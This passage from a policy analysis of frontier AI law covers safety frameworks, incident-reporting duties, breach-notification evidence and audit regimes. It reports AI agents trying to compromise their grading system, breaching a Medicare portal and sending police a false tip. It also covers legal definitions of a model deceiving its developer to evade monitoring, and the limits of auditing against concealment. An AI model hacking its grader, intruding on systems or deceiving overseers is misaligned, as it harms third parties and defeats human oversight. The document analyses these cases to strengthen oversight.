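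The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order. An expert for the agency would testify that a reasonable programme needed a particular measure, and an expert for LabMD would testify that it didn't. The order would give the court no way to decide between them. If the court sided with the FTC anyway, it would be adding a new term to the order, and after enough hearings it would be managing the company's security itself.

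The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security had been inadequate, and objected only to the FTC's order. The two rulings are therefore compatible. A legislature can set a general standard such as "reasonable" for judging past conduct, as negligence law has long done, but a regulator that orders a company to act differently has to be specific. The FTC seems to have accepted this, because its later orders listed measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

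For AI, the delay is at least as worrying as the legal point. The ruling came ten years after the security company found LabMD's file, and by then the laboratory had stopped operating. A dispute that long over a frontier model would probably outlast several generations of models.

### A vague promise and a measurable one

SB 53 could avoid LabMD's problem, because the company itself supplies the specific terms. Whether it does depends on how the company drafts its framework. Suppose two companies write the following promises, with invented numbers:

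- Company A will apply "appropriate" mitigations before it releases a model with significant biological capabilities.
- Company B will give 200 novices a harmless task that resembles part of making a biological weapon. Half of them may use only the internet, and half may also use the model. If the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more, the company will not release it until its filters block at least 98 percent of 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous help.

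Both companies run the same tests and get the same results. Twelve of the 100 people with only the internet succeed, compared with 37 of the 100 who also have the model, a difference of 25 percentage points. The filters block 930 of the 1,000 attempts, or 93 percent. Both companies release their models.

The attorney general needs to prove the two test results and the release date against company B. The same evidence proves little against company A, because the attorney general would have to show that a 25-point increase is "significant" and that filters that stop 93 percent of attempts are not "appropriate". The company could find an expert to testify that its rivals' filters are no better. The state might still win if internal messages showed that the company's safety staff considered the filters inadequate, but it would first have to obtain those messages.

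Company B also has a possible defence. With only 100 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 11 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 36 points, so B could argue that the test did not show that the model crossed the 20-point trigger. B could have prevented this argument by stating that the measured difference is what counts. The filter result is much clearer because it falls 5 points short, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

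The Equifax breach shows the value of a specific commitment. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company's security team told staff to fix a critical software flaw within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Hackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people, and the company didn't notice until July. When the FTC sued in 2019, it could cite the company's own deadline.

But if companies are penalized only for breaking promises, those with careful lawyers will make fewer of them. Company B faces a penalty for breaking a promise that company A never made, even though their models are equally dangerous. A third company could promise to act only if a model raised the success rate by 60 points. That promise would be easy to measure but almost useless. Company B could also delete its trigger before the release. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days, possibly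 after the model was available, although the attorney general could argue that the old promise was binding until the justification was published.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it removed the commitment to pause from that policy, and the removal may not have changed anything California could enforce.

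### Paper compliance

A company can fully follow a detailed plan and still be no safer. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argued that much of privacy law had led to this kind of compliance. Companies responded to vague duties with policies, training courses, impact assessments and records of all this. The documents showed effort but often had little influence on how engineers designed products.

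Waldman built on Lauren Edelman's research into workplace discrimination. Edelman found that employers responded to civil rights law by creating grievance procedures and written policies, and that judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked. Employers therefore ended up shaping what the law required of them.

Oil companies, for example, satisfied a duty to plan for spills without thinking much about what they would do. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the government had approved BP's response plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the animals that needed protection, although walruses do not live in the Gulf. Other large oil companies had filed very similar plans, some of which also mentioned walruses.

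Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* in 2015, after interviewing privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found that privacy officers in the United States and Germany had more influence on business decisions than those in France and Spain. This was partly because US law was vague, so executives could not be sure what the FTC would object to next and relied on their privacy officers to anticipate it. Detailed rules in other countries sometimes encouraged companies to fill in the forms and do no more.

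Waldman objected that privacy officers are a poor guide to what engineers do. In interviews for an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman found that the officers' ideas often had not reached the people designing products. The objection is fair, and Bamberger and Mulligan's subjects also had some reason to describe their own work favourably. But Waldman relied on interviews too, and none of these studies measured whether customers ended up with more privacy. They show that paper compliance is common enough to worry about, but they don't show that company-written plans always lead to it, and the factories Bennear studied did reduce their pollution.

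Both accounts suggest that vague duties work only when companies fear that someone will check what they do as well as what they write. Private lawsuits may add to that fear. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, the lawyer Lily Li expects consumers to use published AI disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. Such lawsuits would make false claims more expensive, but they would give companies another reason to publish cautious, general frameworks.

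### Gathering evidence first or setting standards now

Supporters of SB 53 defend its lack of firm standards as deliberate. Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure backed by outside checks, an approach they called "trust but verify." They wanted early policies to generate better evidence for later ones, because the science of testing AI could not yet produce the kind of evidence that medicine uses.

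In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues apply this reasoning to SB 53. They argue that the law is right to let companies design their own risk management, because companies hold much of the expertise, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The report is not an independent endorsement, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both it and the California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to both, now works at Anthropic. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53 should not be the final step, and think California still needs better ways of evaluating models and has to settle how detailed frameworks should be.

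Conservative and libertarian writers have reached a similar position. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The Reason Foundation prefers rules based on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms, and warns that legislators may turn to stricter measures if the reports become routine paperwork. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes all three state laws as building blocks for a national approach.

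Opponents of this approach think events in the summer of 2026 provided enough evidence to act. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for a law that would let the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. In their view, companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and would keep disclosing too little without such standards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* likewise complained that the state laws left developers "grading their own homework".

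The letter did not specify what the standards should require, such as how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. Several groups have suggested who should decide. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have the government set binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle, and Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a neutral technical agency. One bill in Congress would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for company frameworks by rule, with a 180-day deadline, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A fixed cycle or a deadline would help officials replace an outdated standard, but they would still have to work out what the first one should require.

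Supporters of binding standards can fairly reply that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable every time they release a model, and that they too know less than they would like. Even an imperfect government standard is worthwhile if it improves on what a company under competitive pressure would choose for itself. But a poor standard could do worse, for instance by letting companies stop safety work once they had passed the official test, or by directing their safety staff towards the wrong problem.

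The evidence-first approach also needs standards of some kind. If five developers each design their own test of biological capabilities, a 25-point result at one company and a 10-point result at another may differ more because of the tests than because of the models. Legislators could collect such reports for years without learning where to set a limit. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies disclose, but SB 53 left most of that to the companies.

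A government could therefore require measurable triggers and some common tests before it knows where to set the limits. The EU Code already calls for measurable levels. From January 2027, New York's office could try to go further by writing rules on what companies must publish, including results from a common test. But a developer might challenge a rule on how it must manage risk.

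## Learning of failures: incident reports and the breach-notification precedent

A regulator can read a company's safety framework to learn what the company intends to do. To find out whether the framework works, the regulator has to hear about failures, which the company usually knows about first. Legislators faced the same problem with stolen personal data and responded with breach notification laws, which are now old enough that researchers have measured their effects.

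### From California's law to an unfinished federal rule

A 2002 California law required businesses and state agencies to notify people when someone obtained their unencrypted personal data. It attracted little attention elsewhere until 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker, found that it had sold records to criminals. The company first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After a public outcry, it notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Most other states soon passed their own laws, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018.

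The GDPR sets different thresholds for notifying the regulator and notifying the people affected. A firm must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

In March 2022 the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which covers sectors such as energy, healthcare and transport. Its main purpose is to help the government notice attacks early, send help and warn other likely targets. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which proposed in April 2024 that companies report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule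 Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final incident-reporting rule, and then its own target of May 2026, as Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) recounts. It missed the September target too. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the White House received the rule on 1 October and was still reviewing it on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's likely effective date, nearly five years after the Act.

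Congress passed that Act eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a similar delay would badly undermine a frontier AI law. The state AI laws mostly avoid this problem by putting the definitions and deadlines in the statute, but the legislature then has to amend the statute if a definition turns out to be wrong.

### What the breach laws achieved

American breach-notification laws were meant mainly to reduce identity theft. A customer who knows about a breach can cancel a card or freeze a credit report, and a company that dreads having to notify customers may protect its data better. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

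Romanosky and colleagues used complaints that victims made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. According to an earlier draft that describes the method in detail, they divided the complaints from each of the 50 states into six-month periods, which gave them 800 observations. Eight state laws took effect in 2005 and nineteen in 2006, while five states still had none at the end of 2009. This let them use difference-in-differences to compare states with a law to states without one. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and complaints about fraud.

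This comparison would mislead if states had passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there. The draft shows no sign of this, since states with more identity theft did not act sooner. Even California's law owed a lot to luck. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, listed "a spelling error" and "an afterthought" among the reasons it passed.

An early version of the estimate, with data up to 2007, put the reduction at only 2 percent, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. This was not statistically significant, and in his blog post *Please read more carefully*, Adam Shostack rightly objected to a headline that treated it as proof that the laws didn't work. The later draft put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

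The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The complaints did not reliably identify which thefts came from breaches, so the draft measured the change in all identity theft. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the known cases. If the published figure also refers to all identity theft, thefts caused by breaches must have fallen by at least 17 percent. That is a large drop to expect from breach notification letters, which many people ignored. Fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people ChoicePoint eventually notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

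Better security might explain the rest, if companies improved it for fear of losing customers. Telang, who had worked on the 2011 estimate, later doubted this. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, a hardware chain that lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, because angry customers could leave more easily with a competitor nearby.

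The stores near a competitor showed no sign of having lost business over 20 weeks. The estimate for sales has a margin of error of about 18 percent, but the estimate for customer visits makes a drop of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The study covers only one breach at one retailer, but it suggests that companies may have less to fear from disclosure than legislators had hoped.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. Counts of breaches are hard to interpret, because a notification law also changes how many become known. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year, of which 40 become known, and after the law it has 80, of which 60 become known. Known breaches have risen by half, although actual breaches have fallen by a fifth. But the study also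 found that misuse of the stolen data did not fall, which a change in reporting can't easily explain.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) is the most useful study for AI law because it examines the parts of the breach laws separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states whose identity theft reports had previously followed a similar path.

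| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% lower |
| Firms must notify the people affected | About 3–5% lower |
| Victims can sue | About 3–5% lower |
| Firms must give notice even when the risk is low | About 5% higher |

The increase in the last row may partly reflect people who filed a report because a letter alarmed them. Still, Kesari's results suggest that notifying a regulator does more good than notifying customers, and that too many notices can be counterproductive. This is fairly encouraging for frontier AI laws, which direct reports to governments. But Kesari credits regulators with investigating breaches and recovering damages, so an agency that only collects reports might achieve much less.

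### What developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage).
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury.
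- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. A developer listed on an American stock exchange might have to tell investors sooner, because federal rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material.

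The table draws on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's bill. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois act kept the 72-hour deadline.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
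|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What counts | The four events above | The same | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Developers of models with systemic risk |
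| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
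| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | No routine publication |

New York's reporting deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. When the clock starts may matter as much as how long it runs. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it, so a developer can't delay the deadline by waiting for a complete investigation. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could argue that it only suspected one until its engineers finished investigating.

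The initial report can be very short. California's form has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. A developer may add information later but doesn't have to. The European Code requires much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. Smaller frontier developers also have to report in California and New York, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers.

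### Whether the EU's duty covers near misses

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. This suggests the harm must already have happened. If an agent broke into a power company's network and left without disrupting anything, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The argument would be weaker if the agent had read customers' personal data, since that might violate EU law protecting fundamental rights even if nobody lost money.

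The Code of Practice seems to go further than the Act. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights outside the company's control, which could happen without causing any of the harms the Act lists. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

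But the Code is only a voluntary way of complying with the Act and can't add to what the Act requires. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only if the breach also leads to a listed harm. The AI Office could reply that the Code would then hardly need a separate deadline for breaches. The Code mentions near misses, but mainly as a reason for a company to reassess its framework.

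### Three incidents in 2026

None of these laws clearly required anyone to report any of the incidents below. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so the table shows how they would have applied.

| Incident | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Arguable; 15 days | Arguable; 72 hours | Arguable; 5 days |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful; 5 days if it counts |
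| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, July | No | No | Almost certainly not |

The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so under the American state laws it could be reportable only as deception. The agents had tried to compromise the system that was grading them, which looks like an attempt to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI could answer that this happened during a test of hacking skills, and the state could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would also have to show that the agents had used deception and that their behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A court might well agree with the state, but a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised it that no report was due.

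In Europe, the attack fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach quite well. The dispute would be over whether it led to a listed harm and whether the Act's exclusion for research and testing applied. If the attack had exposed the personal data of Hugging Face's European users, Hugging Face would have had its own duty under the GDPR to report the breach within 72 hours. Breach laws mostly put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, even if another company's model caused the breach.

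Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government was not told until September, at least nine weeks later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose OpenAI had discovered the breach on 15 June and the incident had met every law's definition. New York and Illinois would have required a report by 18 June, the European Code by 20 June and California by 30 June. If OpenAI hadn't discovered it until September, a September report could have been on time under all four. But without death, injury or deception of OpenAI, the state laws probably didn't apply.

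A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with other state bodies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia has its own breach notification law, which applies mainly to organisations that hold personal data, but an agency couldn't have reported an intrusion it hadn't noticed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

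This event falls far outside the American definitions. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not be a frontier model under state law, in which case California would only encourage a report. Requiring an urgent report to an emergency agency about one piece of spam would be excessive. But Anthropic found the tip while reviewing other unintended actions by its models on real websites, and a regulator would want to know if such actions were becoming more common.

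### Why failures go unreported

A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. Home Depot didn't know about its breach for months, and the journalist Brian Krebs was the first to disclose it. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) points out that organisations with weak security may be unable to detect breaches. A careful developer that monitors its agents closely could therefore report more incidents than a careless one. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their models and by accepting reports from outsiders. All three states already let members of the public report incidents.

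Companies may also hide incidents they have noticed. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and didn't disclose the theft for a year. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime.

Prosecution may deter some people from hiding incidents, but companies will also be more willing to report if their reports can't be used against them. The 2022 critical-infrastructure law bars regulators and private plaintiffs from basing a case solely on a company's report. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but has no similar protection. Illinois sends each report directly to its attorney general, so some companies might fear that reporting an incident will lead to prosecution.

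Regulators can miss important cases when they receive too many reports. A survey by the law firm DLA Piper found that European data protection authorities received an average of 363 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Frontier AI is a much smaller field. If a dozen developers each reported ten near misses a month, a regulator would receive 120 reports a month, which a small expert team could read.

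Incident reports are useful only if someone reads them. After several deaths from faulty tyres, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required carmakers to send the safety regulator regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints. In 2007 an official at the regulator proposed investigating why airbags in some General Motors cars had failed to open, but the regulator decided against it. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked their faulty ignition switches to 124 deaths. Government auditors criticised the regulator's data and analysis in 2015.

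More detailed forms can help officials connect one report with another. CISA's new voluntary form, released in November, asks about attackers' methods and adopts standard terms for them, MeriTalk reported. California's short statement could make such comparisons difficult. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and they think it needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who contributed to their report, has since joined the office that receives California's incident reports.

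### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension. Crimes and accidents are excluded, and airlines must report accidents separately. Flying has become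 much safer since then, but it is hard to say how much the reports contributed because aircraft and training have also improved.

Frontier AI could have a similar system alongside the existing duties. Developers might have a few days to report any model that escaped a test environment or entered an outside computer system without permission, even if it did no harm. They could count minor events, such as the false tip, in the quarterly risk summaries that California already requires from large developers. A neutral body could then warn other companies about a weakness in one company's test environment before their own agents found it.

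Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about a dozen frontier developers. Everyone in the industry would recognise a report about 1,200 escaped agents. A reporting system would therefore have to depend more on legal protection, which would also have to cover the engineers who see the near misses. SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

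If reporting a near miss protects a company from penalties, it might report mainly to avoid a fine it deserved. The FAA limits this by denying protection for deliberate violations and to pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. A company running thousands of agents might struggle to stay eligible under the five-year rule, so an AI version would probably need to exclude repeated failures of the same kind instead.

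## Checking what companies say: audits and government testing

Companies write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, so a regulator with no other source of information has to take their word. An outsider can check whether a company followed its own plan, whether the plan is good enough, and whether the model is dangerous. Each question needs different evidence, and people can easily mistake a reassuring answer to one for an answer to another.

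Company B, in the earlier example, promised to hold back a model that raised novices' success rate by 20 percentage points until its filters blocked 98 percent of dangerous requests. An auditor with the test records and the release date could establish that B broke its promise. The auditor would also need a standard for comparison and someone who understands biological weapons to judge whether 20 points was a sensible trigger. The auditor would have to test the model, preferably with the filters switched off, to find out how much it helps novices. Company A, which promised only "appropriate" mitigations, might pass an audit of whether it kept its promise because it gave the auditor so little to check.

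### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how confident an auditor can be in the result.

| Level | Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, through its ordinary interface, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
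| 2: moderate | Months with several systems, including with safeguards removed; unredacted documents; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years of full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
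| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, down to the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Their cost estimates are rough, but even a $1 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold only 0.2 percent of its revenue. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, so they have some stake in more auditing.

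The levels measure confidence, so an auditor at level 3 could be nearly certain that a company had followed a bad plan. An auditor's findings about one model also may not apply to the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models at once, including research models and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Suppose a company has 40 versions and one of them lacks an important safeguard. An auditor who examines eight at random has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If the company picks the eight, the chance may be close to zero.

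Audit results also go out of date. A developer can change the risk without changing the model itself, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw those conclusions when the conditions change. They suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving things such as governance, a fresh review after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

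### Illinois requires an audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Some technology trade groups opposed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took their endorsement as a sign that the leading companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

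Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, disclosures and public statements, and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. Nobody has to say whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably get a clean report.

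The audit could still include testing the model itself, because the same rules forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a company's claim that its model is low-risk, a thorough auditor might repeat some of the tests behind it, while a less thorough one could read only the company's summary.

Which of these happens may depend on what the auditor can access. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention staff interviews or access to models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests might have to argue that model access falls under "materials". Without testing, the audit would not reach even level 1.

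The auditor's report must list any material deviations from the rules, recommend improvements, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a copy it has redacted itself, and sends the same redacted copy to the state. The act exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests, but it gives officials no express right to demand one. The developer has no separate duty to follow the auditor's recommendations, although the attorney general could use a documented deviation as evidence.

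### California regulates the auditors

California has done nearly the reverse, by setting rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the state can remove them from the registry for violations.

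The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks and set procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or cybersecurity lapses. Newsom moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and set a December 2027 deadline for the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

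A developer's main legal reason to volunteer for an audit is that it may help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also help the plaintiff if the auditor had warned about the problem that caused the harm.

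Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that a panel Newsom convened has since recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. These measures would cover all three questions, including whether a company's plan is adequate. They were still only recommendations in early December, and California's legislators were due back on 7 December.

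### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check them, an outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

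After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced the first dates, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

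So the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help write better standards, but would then be checking its own work, which California will forbid its registered auditors from doing.

The Accord has auditors report to the board committee but does not mention publishing their findings, so the public might learn only that each company has an auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the arrangement to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, when models were much weaker. The Accord is somewhat more concrete because it now has deadlines, but companies are not legally required to meet them.

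### Government testers

Government institutes mostly investigate whether a model is dangerous. They have two advantages over private auditors: the company doesn't pay them, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But in Britain and the United States, companies can refuse to take part.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. The separate federal review of up to 30 days before release is also voluntary and focuses on hacking. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks as saying that the review should apply only to models with a "meaningful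 step-change in cyber capabilities", so a model whose main danger was biological might not qualify.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of the most informative tests, including the one in which a version of Claude Mythos broke through the harder practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. This proves that the model can do it, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Ten failures would have been harder to interpret, because a success rate of 25 percent would still have been possible and the testers might have missed a technique that a criminal would find.

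The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model under Article 92, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses access can face a fine. The dispute over internal research models also affects these powers, since a company could argue that the office has no right to evaluate a model the Act does not cover.

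| Regime | Who checks | Main question | Must the company cooperate? | Who chooses the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor | Did the company follow the law and its own plan? | Yes, from 2028 | The company |
| California SB 813 | Private body that the state has designated | Depends on the audit | No | The company |
| White House Accord | Outside auditor or evaluator | Do the controls work as the company intends? | No | The company |
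| EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts it appoints | Any of the three | Yes | The AI Office |
| US and UK institutes | Government testers | Is the model dangerous? | No | The government |

### Whether certified companies suffered fewer breaches

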